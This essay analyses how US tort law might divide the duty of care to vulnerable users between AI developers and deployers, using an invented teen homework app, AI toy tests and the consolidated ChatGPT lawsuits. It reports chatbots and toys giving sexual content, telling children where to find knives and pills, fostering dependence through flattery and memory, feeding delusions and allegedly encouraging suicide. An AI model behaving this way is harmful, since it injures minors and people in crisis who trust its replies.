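# Dividing the duty of care to vulnerable users between AI developers and the companies that deploy their models

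## The companies in the chain and the law that applies to them

Two companies are often responsible for building an app that runs on artificial intelligence (AI). The developer trains a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that can be used in many different products, and supplies it to other businesses. The deployer, which some statutes call the "operator", builds a product on that model and offers it to users. If the product injures someone, a court may have to decide how to divide the duty of care between the two companies. A duty of care is the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure a person, and a negligence claim fails without one.

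About half of American adults use chatbots, and one in ten turns to them for emotional support or advice, according to surveys cited in the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. It also cites a 2025 survey in which 12% of teenagers used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. Families have sued over deaths that they blame on chatbots. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the common law of torts, the judge-made rules on compensation for injuries, largely governs such suits for now. Judges have split duties along a supply chain before, for instance between drug makers and prescribing doctors (the "learned intermediaries" whom a maker may warn in place of the patient) and between manufacturers and their component suppliers.

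### From the user's question to the model's reply

A model is a mathematical function with a vast number of numerical weights, which are more or less random when training starts. A learning algorithm feeds in a piece of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. After enough repetitions, the model is good only at continuing text.

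Further training, or fine-tuning, turns the model into something that answers questions. People write instructions with good answers for the model to learn from, or they rate its answers so that training can reward the kind they prefer. Fine-tuning can add a skill, such as answering legal questions, or suppress a behaviour, such as giving advice on making weapons. A deployer can also fine-tune a model if it has the weights or the developer offers fine-tuning as a service.

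Suppose a teenager types a question into an app. The question goes first to the deployer's server, where software combines it with the recent conversation and any records it retrieves about the user. The combined text typically opens with the system prompt, the deployer's standing instructions to the model, which the user normally does not see. The software sends this text to the developer through an API (application programming interface), the connection that carries text to a model on the developer's machines and returns the replies. The model generates its reply using this text and the weights set by training. Either company may run a filter on the reply before the teenager reads it.

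In this set-up, an app's memory is a database plus code that selects what to copy from it. If the code doesn't copy a fact, that fact has no effect on the reply, even if the user once stated it plainly.

Real products can have more links than this. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical workplace mental health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A company database supplies their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the combination as a mental health crisis. The model receives a crisis plan and writes a therapeutic reply, and the employee's passing remark ends in a formal report. The example matters for liability because it illustrates how parts that each did roughly what their owner intended can together produce an outcome nobody wanted. Neumann and Singh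 add that each party typically sees and controls only the parts it manages, so usually nobody can observe the whole chain.

### Who runs the model

How much a developer can do about a dangerous reply depends on how it has released the model.

In the simplest arrangement, the developer runs its own chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Google with Gemini. One company trains the model, writes the system prompt, keeps the memory and deals with the user, so there is hardly any duty to divide.

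In the second arrangement, a deployer uses a hosted model. The deployer designs the app and decides what to send to the model, but the developer keeps the weights and, with them, a good deal of control. The developer can watch for suspicious patterns of use, require proof of a user's age or profession before allowing access to certain capabilities, retrain the model when someone finds a flaw, and cut off a customer. Ramakrishnan calls these measures "decidedly imperfect" but says they still provide substantial protection.

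A hosted model also comes with a contract, including a usage policy that sets out what deployers and users may do with it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, has prohibitions for everyone, extra requirements for high-risk uses, and additional guidelines for some other products, including those that serve minors. The guidelines for products that serve minors list measures a customer might add, such as age verification, content filtering and monitoring, and require the customer to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. Anthropic says it gives customers this work because they are "best situated" to understand how their users will behave. Anthropic may also supply a child-safety system prompt, undertakes to audit customers periodically, and may suspend those that persistently fall short.

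Terms like these settle matters between the two companies, but they do much less to settle what either owes an injured teenager who never signed them. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, explains that the general duty of care does not come from contract, although a contract can sometimes limit it, and that a company owes the duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

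In the third arrangement, the developer posts the model's weights online, and the deployer downloads them and runs the model on its own or rented machines. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, notes that this takes only a one-off interaction between the two, whereas API access is a continuing relationship. After the download, the developer cannot monitor or correct the model, and anyone with modest technical skill can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it. Most of the practical control therefore passes to the deployer, but the developer still decided to publish the weights, and a court can ask whether that decision was careless.

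These arrangements can overlap. A developer may let customers fine-tune a hosted model through the API, or may build a version for one customer, in which case the developer will probably know more about the intended users. In *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, a record of a discussion in Singapore between industry, government and academia, Norhashim treats deployers' growing ability to fine-tune models as a reason to share responsibility more evenly. That argument is persuasive where the deployer's training caused the problem, but it has little bearing on a deployer that did not modify the model.

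### Careless conduct and defective products

An injured user in the United States has two main routes to compensation.

The first is negligence. The user must prove four things:

- **Duty:** the company owed the user reasonable care.
- **Breach:** its conduct fell short of that standard.
- **Causation:** the breach led to the injury.
- **Damage:** the user suffered a loss of a kind the law compensates.

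Some teachers list five elements of negligence, as the course outline *Torts notes* does. They split causation into two elements, one for whether the breach contributed to the harm at all and one for whether the defendant should be liable for that kind of harm.

To prove causation, a claimant must show that the careless part of the defendant's conduct caused the injury. Suppose a model gives advice that injures a user, and the developer had carelessly skipped a round of safety tests. The user must show that the tests would have prevented the injury, perhaps because the developer would then have added a safeguard. Nobody can establish this by examining the model's weights. Ramakrishnan thinks this difficulty is manageable because courts have often relaxed the burden of proof where it would exclude a whole class of deserving claimants. The requirement to prove damage can also be an obstacle,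 because negligence law covers purely emotional injury only in narrow circumstances.

The second route is products liability, in which the court looks for a defect in the product instead of the careless act that negligence requires. Many courts follow the rules in the Restatements, which are summaries of American tort law by the American Law Institute, a private body. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a casebook chapter, reprints the main provisions. Under the 1965 version's rule of strict liability, which the vast majority of states adopted, a commercial seller of a defective and unreasonably dangerous product is liable for physical harm even if it took "all possible care", and even if the victim bought nothing from it. The 1998 version distinguishes three kinds of defect.

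A *manufacturing defect* exists when a product departs from its intended design. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), a driver said that his new truck's rear axle had come loose and made him crash. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial court had not required the jury to decide whether the truck deviated from Ford's specifications. If a part matches its specifications but is too weak, the defect is in the design. The manufacturing defect category fits AI badly, since every user of a given model gets the same weights, and Ramakrishnan doubts that even egregious model behaviour belongs in it.

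A product has a *design defect* when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe. It has a *warning defect* when the same is true of reasonable instructions or warnings. Both definitions include what "a predecessor in the commercial chain" could have done. Under that wording, a deployer could be liable for selling an app without a safeguard that only the developer could build.

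Strict liability is therefore less strict than it sounds. The seller's care is irrelevant for a manufacturing defect, but the tests for design and warnings depend on what was foreseeable and reasonable. Ramakrishnan observes that some versions of these tests come quite close to negligence. The remaining difference is that a jury in a design case compares the product with a safer one and need not find that anyone at the company behaved badly.

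Products liability applies only if the app is a "product". Many courts used to say that software was not, because it was intangible or because the complaint was really about a service or ideas, but some have since changed their position. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) describes the leading chatbot case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A federal court in Florida treated a character chatbot as a product for claims arising from defects such as missing age verification, but not for claims about what the chatbot had expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial. Ramakrishnan regards ordinary negligence as the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, so a claimant would be unwise to rely on products liability alone.

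### Who counts as a vulnerable user

A vulnerable user is someone who is more likely to be harmed, or less able to protect themselves, because of age, illness, crisis or dependence. Children are the obvious example, and the Congressional Research Service also names older adults.

The definition describes a person, but a person's exposure changes from one conversation to the next. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposal for governing humanlike AI, attributes vulnerability to a combination of the user's condition, the content of the exchange, the user's developing relationship with the system, and the technical setting, including whether the system has persistent memory. On this view, a company does not need to know a user's diagnosis, because it can see the signs in what the user says and does. That seems right for someone who grows desperate over an evening's chat, but it works less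 well for physical illness. A question about cough syrup looks the same whoever types it, and the danger may depend on something the user mentioned weeks ago.

There is some evidence that chatbots behave worse with vulnerable users. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested several chatbots with simulated users who had various psychological vulnerabilities, and found their behaviour significantly more concerning than with a simulated healthy adult who made the same kinds of request. The chatbots' behaviour also depended on what the user wanted. Replies to simulated users with obsessive-compulsive disorder were generally less concerning, except when those users sought to depend on the chatbot or were planning something risky. These were simulations of mental illness, so they apply to a question about medicines only by analogy. But *Who's in Charge?*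 (2026), a study of actual usage, found that severely vulnerable people do bring their crises to chatbots, including some who have robust support elsewhere in their lives.

### The study app

The following case is invented. It serves as a common set of facts on which to try out each legal rule.

A twelve-person firm sells a homework and chat app for teenagers. The app runs on a hosted model that the firm accesses through the developer's API. The developer's terms require customers to add safeguards for minors, but the developer never asked the firm who the app was for.

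A 15-year-old tells the app that she takes a prescribed antidepressant, and the app stores this. Six weeks later she asks whether she can add an over-the-counter sleep medicine. The app sends her question to the model without the information about the antidepressant. The model's answer is yes, and she ends up in hospital.

Her injury is physical, so damage is easy to establish, but the other elements are open to argument. The firm knew that its users were teenagers, held the one fact that made the question dangerous, and wrote the code that left that fact out of what it sent to the model. The developer built the model that answered yes to a question about medicines without first checking what else she was taking. It also had a rule about minors but did not find out whether it applied to this customer. Each company can point to something the other could have done. The firm could have sent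 the stored fact with the question, and the developer could have trained the model to check for other medicines before answering. The open questions are which company should have warned her, which should have built the safeguard, and who pays.

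## Finding out what each company knew and could control

Before dividing the duty of care in the study app case, a court must establish what each company knew, what it could have found out with reasonable effort, and what it had the power to change. Courts consider what a company could have found out because otherwise it could avoid liability by not investigating.

Often one company knows who is using a model and another can change it. A deployer may know every user's age but be unable to alter the model's weights, and the developer, which can retrain the model, may not know that children are using it.

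### What each company normally sees and can change

The table describes the usual arrangement, with a hosted model.

| | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Chooses the training data and safety tests, and can retrain the model | Sees only how the finished model behaves, but can sometimes fine-tune it |
| Default refusals | Decides which requests the model should turn down, and can add filters | Can ask for stricter behaviour in the system prompt, and can filter replies itself |
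| API traffic | Can inspect requests and replies from all its customers, within its privacy terms | Sees its own app's traffic only |
| User's age | Does not know it unless the deployer passes it on or the conversation gives it away | Can ask for it, check it or estimate it |
| System prompt | Can read it in the traffic but does not write it | Writes it |
| Memory | Sees only the stored facts that the app sends | Decides what to store and what to send |
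| Interface | Normally has no part in it | Designs the screens, warnings and time limits |
| Referral to crisis services | Can train the model to suggest a helpline | Can display a local number, alert a parent or bring in a member of staff |

The deployer usually knows more about the user, but the developer sees traffic from all its customers. It may therefore notice a mistake that turns up in a hundred apps but only once or twice in each, too rarely for any single deployer to notice.

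If the deployer runs downloaded weights itself, the developer controls little beyond the original training decisions, and the deployer takes over monitoring for misuse. A court examining what the developer knew would then focus on what the developer's tests had shown by the day of release and what uses it expected at that time.

### Whether developers ask who the product is for

A developer can find out whether a product is for children by asking the customer. In March 2026 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published a study of whether developers ask, *Not for Kids. Found in Toys.* Its researchers signed up for developer access with OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. Landymore reports in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that only Anthropic asked how they planned to use its models or whether their product was for minors. The other four asked "no substantive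 vetting questions" and required only basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. The researchers then built a chatbot simulating an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, each time in less than 15 minutes.

PIRG also found at least five toys on sale whose sellers claimed to use Google's Gemini models, although Google says that developers may not use its AI in products for minors. In *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, da Costa reports that over 20 toys run on OpenAI's models. These counts are uncertain because a seller's claim is weak evidence of which model a toy uses.

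OpenAI replied that its rules on minors apply to every developer using its API and that it acts against developers who break them. It added that it runs classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to help prevent harm to minors. It had previously said that the toymakers were responsible for keeping minors safe. RJ Cross, who co-wrote the study, told Landymore's publication that an AI company should at least want a list of customers who say they are making a product for children.

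Such a list would be a very small burden, which matters in negligence because a court considers the burden of a precaution when deciding whether a company should have taken it. A customer might lie, but the developer could then show that it had asked. The study covered only signing up, so it doesn't show how quickly the developers would have noticed the simulated bears if children had started talking to them.

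If courts looked only at actual knowledge, developers would also have a reason not to ask the question, because a claimant could use the answer against them. Anthropic would be in a worse position than the four companies that did not ask. Courts can avoid this by holding a developer responsible for facts that one question would have revealed.

A developer may receive information about a product's intended users without asking for it. If a system prompt describes the app as a homework helper for teenagers, the developer's servers receive that description with every request, even if no employee reads it. A court might hesitate to call that knowledge, but a developer whose classifiers already scan traffic for harm to minors would struggle to argue that it could not also scan for products aimed at minors.

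A developer can also be expected to foresee that its model might be used in a children's product. In December 2025, Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media for families, surveyed 1,004 parents of children up to age 8. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that 49% had bought AI toys or similar ones, or were considering it.

### The Kumma teddy bear

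FoloToy, a Singapore company, makes Kumma, a talking teddy bear that originally ran on an OpenAI model. PIRG tested Kumma and three other AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland* (2025), its annual report on toy safety. The bear explained how to light a match and where to find pills. The news agency AFP reported that when the researchers brought up sexual kinks, the bear went into detail and asked about the user's preferences. In other conversations, some lasting up to an hour, it became even more graphic.

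OpenAI suspended FoloToy in November 2025, after PIRG reported its findings, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). In a statement to Fox Business, OpenAI said of its rules on minors, "we monitor and enforce them" (*Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*).

FoloToy took the bear off sale. Santa Clara University's *Bunnies that switch voices, sunflowers that claim to be cacti* reports that it was back a week later, after what the company called a "rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement" of its safety modules. AFP found that FoloToy's website by then listed the chatbot's source as Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

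By March 2026 FoloToy nevertheless claimed to provide access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models, while OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. Landymore considers several explanations. FoloToy's claim may have been false, in which case OpenAI had nothing to do with the bear's later conversations. FoloToy may have opened a new account under another name, which would make OpenAI's light checks at sign-up look worse. Or it may have used one of OpenAI's open-weight models, whose traffic OpenAI cannot see.

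OpenAI could cut off FoloToy's access, but did so only after an outside group had published its results. A court would want to know whether OpenAI's monitoring had flagged the bear's conversations before then, and who saw the flags. The suspension also gave children limited protection, because FoloToy still had the bear and its customers and, by its own account, needed only another company's chatbot to resume sales.

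### When nobody can identify the maker

In November 2026 the BBC published a test of My Baby Bunny, a £75 plush toy on sale in the UK for children as young as three. A reporter asked the toy how babies are made and then asked it to define the word "sexual". Stan (2026) reports in *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* that the toy appeared to mishear her. It replied "I can't help with killing you" and told her to ring the emergency services and keep clear of any possible means of self-harm. After the reporter objected that she had never raised that subject, the toy apologised.

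The fault may have been in the speech recognition software, which turns sound into text for the model. If the text that reached the model mentioned killing, a crisis message was a reasonable response, and the model's developer may have done nothing wrong. A log of that text would largely settle whether this happened. But the BBC could not find out who made the toy, even after asking the website that sold it, people in the industry and companies it thought might be responsible.

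The problem may extend well beyond one toy. *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reports at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing. Retailers can require information that developers do not ask for. In December 2026, Amazon removed AI toys from several brands, including Miko, Curio, GoLabs and Alilo, according to the campaign group Fairplay. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) quotes Amazon as saying that such brands need its approval in advance and must meet extra safety and privacy requirements.

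The model's developer may also not know which products use its model. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it had no direct relationship with the toymaker Alilo and had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain (Harding, 2025, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). If an Alilo toy did use a hosted OpenAI model, its requests may have come through another company's account. Miko says that it uses its own model and not a general one such as ChatGPT (NewsNation, *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*). A court would need account records or server logs to check statements like these.

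### The developers' rules on minors

Developers tend to set stricter age limits for their own chatbots than for products that other companies build on the same models. OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their chatbots, and Anthropic bars everyone under 18. But as Landymore points out, these limits do not seem to apply to third-party products. xAI asked the PIRG researchers no substantive questions about what they were building when they signed up.

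Google has the strictest rule for API customers because it forbids products for minors. If the study app ran on a Google model, the firm behind the app would have been in breach of Google's terms from the day it launched. But a ban gives a developer limited legal protection if customers openly ignore it. Since PIRG published its findings, Google has had notice of toys whose sellers claim to use Gemini, and a court could ask what Google did to check those claims.

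OpenAI's *Business terms* allow customers to let minors use the services only if a parent or guardian consents. Customers may not send OpenAI personal information about children under 13 or below "the applicable age of digital consent".

The restriction on personal information could sometimes make an app less safe. An app for ten-year-olds may have a record that a child takes a certain medicine, and the model may need that information to answer a question safely, but sending it might break the contract. The deployer could remove anything that identifies the child before sending the request, or check for dangerous drug combinations on its own server. This is less of a problem for a 15-year-old in the United States, where the age cutoff is usually 13.

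OpenAI's *Usage policies* also restrict content. When OpenAI suspended FoloToy in November 2025, the version in force barred customers from exposing minors to graphic sexual or violent material, encouraging unhealthy dieting or promoting dangerous challenges to them. A polite but mistaken answer about a sleep medicine does not resemble any of the listed harms to minors. The current version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on 20 November 2026 and calls responsible use "a shared priority".

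Anthropic allows customers to serve minors if they add safeguards, but its documents leave some doubt about how binding this condition is. In its guidelines for organisations serving minors, Anthropic writes that customers "should implement" safeguards and that the technical measures "may include" several examples. *Child safety guidance for developers*, also from Anthropic, describes the same guidelines as setting out safeguards that the company "requires". In a dispute, a deployer's lawyer would quote the first document to argue that the safeguards were optional, while a developer's lawyer would quote the second. Anthropic also tells customers that their duties to guard against the sexual exploitation of children apply whatever the size of their platform, so a twelve-person firm could not use its size as a defence for failing in those duties.

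These documents are good evidence of what a developer foresaw and what it told its customers to do. Whether the developer could then rely on its customers to follow those instructions is a separate legal question.

A developer's own products can also be evidence, because they show which protections it knows how to build. OpenAI's Atlas browser hides explicit links from teenagers by default, and its Sora video app filters additional content for them and turns off infinite scrolling, according to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*. These protections are part of the finished apps, so a deployer that uses only the model would have to build its own.

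### How well added safeguards work

A deployer can add a system prompt, filters or further training to make a general model more suitable for children, but tests of AI toys suggest that a good deal of unsuitable material still gets through. Common Sense Media (2026) found that all the toys it tested had guardrails around sensitive topics, yet 27% of their outputs were not appropriate for children, including some about self-harm and drugs.

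PIRG tested seven toys for its November 2026 report. Two of them, a panda from GoLabs and a bunny from Alilo, talked explicitly about sex and explained where in a home to look for dangerous objects. The panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives. Both toys' safety filters became less reliable as the conversations continued, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). A company that tests only the first few replies could therefore miss the problem. The developer can train a model to behave consistently over long conversations, and the deployer can limit their length.

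Neither set of results includes a comparison of the same model with and without the toymaker's additions, so it is hard to tell which company's safeguards failed. In a lawsuit, an expert witness could make that comparison by sending the user's question to the model alone and then through the full app. The expert would need the version of the model that the user had used, and would have to repeat the question many times because a model's answers vary.

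### The records to ask for

Very little of this information is public. More than 100 experts and organisations have asked AI toy companies, in a letter, to be open about their "product design, data practices and safety testing regimes", according to Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies*. Senators complained in a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) that sellers reveal little about how they collect, transmit, keep and use children's data.

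A lawsuit gives an injured user more power to obtain evidence, because each side can demand documents from the other and subpoena outsiders, such as a company that hosts the app's database. Companies may delete logs after a short time, so the user's lawyer should immediately ask both the developer and the deployer to preserve them.

The known facts about the study app fill in much of the earlier table. The last column lists the records that could confirm those facts or supply the missing ones.

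| | Developer | The firm | Records to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Trained a model that said yes without asking what else the girl was taking | May or may not have fine-tuned the model | Developer's test results on questions about medicines; any fine-tuning records |
| Default refusals | Had no refusal or filter that stopped this answer | Had no filter that stopped it either | Both companies' filter settings; the firm's tests before launch |
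| API traffic | Received the question without the antidepressant | Sent it in that form | Both companies' logs of the request and reply |
| User's age | Had a rule about minors but never asked who the app was for | Knew that its users were teenagers | Sign-up form, emails between the companies, the firm's advertising |
| System prompt | Could have read it | Wrote it; the wording is not yet known | Every version, with dates |
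| Memory | Did not receive the stored fact | Held the fact for six weeks and wrote the code that left it out | Database entry; the code and its history of changes |
| Interface | Had no part in it | Designed it; any warning about medicines is not yet known | Screenshots from the day of the question |
| Referral | Supplied a model that did not send her to a pharmacist or doctor | Could have built in such a referral | Both companies' instructions for health questions |

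The two logs of the request are probably the most useful items on the list. If the antidepressant appears in neither, the developer never received that information. The firm could respond that any developer should expect users to leave out important details, and that a safer model would have checked for other medicines. The developer's test results would then matter a great deal, because they might show that it saw the model make the same mistake before release.

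## Deciding who owes a duty of care to a vulnerable user

Even complete records of what each company knew don't establish whether either had a duty to act on it. A judge decides that as a matter of law, often before a jury hears the case.

American courts generally find a duty in two situations, and claims against AI companies tend to combine them. A company owes reasonable care when its own conduct creates a foreseeable risk of physical injury. When the danger comes from someone else, or from the user's own illness, the company normally has a duty to protect only if it has a special relationship with the person in danger or the person causing the danger.

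### Creating a risk

California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries that result from their lack of ordinary care, so a defendant who wants an exemption must argue for one. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), the California Supreme Court listed factors for judges to weigh, including how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, how far a duty would prevent future harm, and how much the duty would burden the defendant and affect the community. Judges apply these factors to a whole category of conduct, such as supplying a model that answers health questions, and leave the details of each case to the jury.

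A chatbot's bad advice fits this rule fairly well. Someone who tells a stranger that two medicines are safe together has acted, and the stranger may be worse off for having asked. The developer built the system that produces the answer and the deployer put it in front of the user, so neither is a bystander. Each may reply that the other company's choices came between its own conduct and the harm. That argument mostly concerns breach and causation, although the "connection" factor allows a judge to consider it early.

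### Protecting someone from a danger the company did not create

A bystander usually has no legal duty to rescue a stranger. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) describes how Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They alerted the campus police, who let him go after he promised to avoid her. He later killed her.

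In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or ought to conclude, that a patient is a serious threat to an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. The campus police had also been warned about the patient, Poddar, but the court found that they owed his victim, Tarasoff, no duty because they had no special relationship with either of them. By Lior's count, 29 states now impose a similar duty on therapists, 17 more only permit them to disclose a threat, and four do neither.

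*Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018) extended the idea beyond therapy. A UCLA student who had been hearing voices stabbed a classmate, Katherine Rosen, in a chemistry laboratory. The California Supreme Court held that a university must take reasonable care to protect its students from foreseeable violence during curricular activities. The court gave weight to students' dependence on the university for a safe environment and to the university's control over that environment. It also noted that universities owe this duty to a limited group of people, not to the public at large.

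A deployer with registered teenage users has some of these features, since it knows who the users are, sets the rules and can contact them. A companion app that encourages users to confide in it every day resembles the university more than a homework app does, because its users may come to depend on it. But the app's maker controls only the conversation, not a physical setting like the university's laboratory.

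The developer of a hosted model is further from the user, and *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) suggests how much that distance matters. Three athletes sued over sexual abuse by their coach when they were teenagers. The California courts allowed the claim against USA Taekwondo, which registered coaches and could bar them from its competitions. They rejected the claim against the US Olympic Committee, which could require USA Taekwondo to adopt protective policies but did not control the coaches directly. A developer that can audit a deployer or cut it off looks rather like the Olympic Committee. The comparison fails in one respect, because the developer's own model writes the replies, while the Olympic Committee did no coaching.

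### Whether to extend Tarasoff to AI companies

Lior argues for a narrow duty to protect, which would arise when an automated system flags a conversation as dangerous. A therapist who warns someone has to break a strict promise of confidentiality. AI companies have made weaker promises, so Lior thinks requiring them to act should be easier to justify.

Two events from 2026 illustrate the proposal. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Roostelaar, a user in British Columbia. Staff discussed telling the authorities but decided the conversations did not meet the company's threshold of immediate risk. In February 2026, she carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge. In *Gavalas v. Google*, filed that March, a father alleges that the Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to kill himself. According to the complaint, the son's account was flagged 38 times in five weeks but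 never restricted.

Lior also gives reasons for caution. Trained therapists struggle to predict violence, and moderators reading chat logs would probably do no better. Violent language is common online, so a company with millions of users would report many harmless people. Often nobody can identify a potential victim. A broad duty could encourage surveillance. It could also lead companies to stop monitoring so that they have nothing to act on, though Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as a defence.

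The false-alarm problem is serious if the company's only option is to call the police. It is much smaller for precautions such as ending a conversation or displaying a crisis line, which a court could require without also requiring reports to the police. The problem nearly disappears when a victim has already come forward. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her. A San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep his account locked and hand over his chat logs, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports. OpenAI said it had suspended the account when it first learned of the situation, the day before she sued.

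### What changes when the user is vulnerable

A user's vulnerability mostly affects how much care is reasonable once a duty exists, and rarely creates a duty by itself. Under California's standard jury instructions, adults must anticipate the ordinary behaviour of children and be more careful with them than with other adults. A teenager may leave out an important detail or take a confident answer at face value, so a company that invites teenagers to ask questions should plan for that. Under the same instructions, jurors compare a child's own conduct with that of a reasonably careful child of the same age and experience, which makes it harder to blame a 15-year-old for trusting an app.

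The products liability rule on allergies offers an analogy for users whose sensitivity is less visible. Under comment k to section 2 of the 1998 products liability Restatement, a seller must warn about an ingredient if a substantial number of people are allergic to it and consumers generally don't know that it is dangerous or don't know that the product contains it. The number need not be large if the reaction is severe. A seller has no duty to warn about a reaction unique to one person.

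Applying the rule to chatbots means asking how many users react badly. In August 2025 OpenAI reported more than 700 million weekly users of ChatGPT. If one in 100,000 developed delusions after long conversations (an invented rate), that would be 7,000 people. OpenAI could argue that this is a tiny proportion, while the plaintiffs would emphasise the total and the severity of the injury. Comment k sets no threshold for deciding between them. It also concerns physical reactions to ingredients, so a court would be applying it to chatbots by analogy.

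Another rule, that a defendant takes the victim as found, applies later in the case. If careless conduct would have made most people drowsy but puts an unusually frail person in hospital, the defendant pays for the hospital stay. The rule increases what a careless company owes, but it does not make careful conduct careless.

### Suicide and the chain of causation

Courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own independent act, which broke the causal link to the defendant's earlier conduct. They made exceptions where the defendant had custody of the person, as a hospital or jail does, or had caused a mental condition that produced an uncontrollable impulse. A California appeals court accepted the second exception in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). Many courts today consider whether the suicide was foreseeable. If the risk of suicide is what made the defendant's conduct careless, the suicide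 does not excuse that conduct.

Courts reached different results in two older cases that could inform how the law treats chatbots. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal 24-year-old had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. A company could compare its chatbot to the pastors, who were not therapists and had no custody of the man. In *Eisel v. Board of Education* (1991), however, Maryland's highest court held that school counsellors who learned that a 13-year-old was talking about suicide had to make reasonable efforts to prevent it, for example by telling her father. Her age and the school's role distinguished the case from *Nally*.

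*Nally* also concerned a failure to help, while the recent complaints allege active encouragement. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a post on a University of Minnesota law journal's site, quotes from two of them. When 16-year-old Adam Raine worried that his parents would blame themselves for his death, ChatGPT allegedly replied that he did not "owe them survival". On the morning 23-year-old Zane Shamblin died, it allegedly told him to "rest easy". If the logs contain such replies, the plaintiffs can argue that ChatGPT helped cause the deaths, and they would not need to show a special relationship to establish a duty.

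### The ChatGPT cases

Most of the current litigation concerns ChatGPT, which OpenAI both develops and offers to the public. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy brought together 12 California suits as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026, JCCP 5431) in San Francisco Superior Court. OpenAI supported this, while the Raine family and First County Bank opposed it. The order paused the suits, including any challenges to the complaints, until a coordinating judge took over.

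The plaintiffs' petition, which covered eight cases, alleges that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable testing or warnings and designed it to foster dependence through a memory that accumulated intimate details, a humanlike manner, flattery and constant availability. Five of the cases concern deaths, including those of two minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Four of the eight rely on negligence per se, which lets a plaintiff prove carelessness by showing that the defendant broke a safety law. The petition cites California's criminal provisions on assisting suicide and involuntary manslaughter.

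The group had grown quickly to about two dozen suits by a hearing in July, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Microsoft is also a defendant. In August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

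More suits followed in October. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, describes one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental health problems. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If the account of his mental health is accurate, OpenAI could not easily portray him as unusually sensitive, and his age would be his main vulnerability.

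OpenAI's defences focus on causation and foreseeability. Kang's (2025) *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* reports that in *Raine*, the company said the boy's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that in a federal suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. The misuse defence is weaker for a minor, because OpenAI could foresee that some teenagers would break its rules.

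In Connecticut, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. First County Bank, which represents Adams's estate, sued in San Francisco in December 2025. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025) described the lawsuit as the first against an AI company over harm to a third party. Soelberg's estate sued in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. Both estates claim defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death and a breach of California's Unfair Competition Law.

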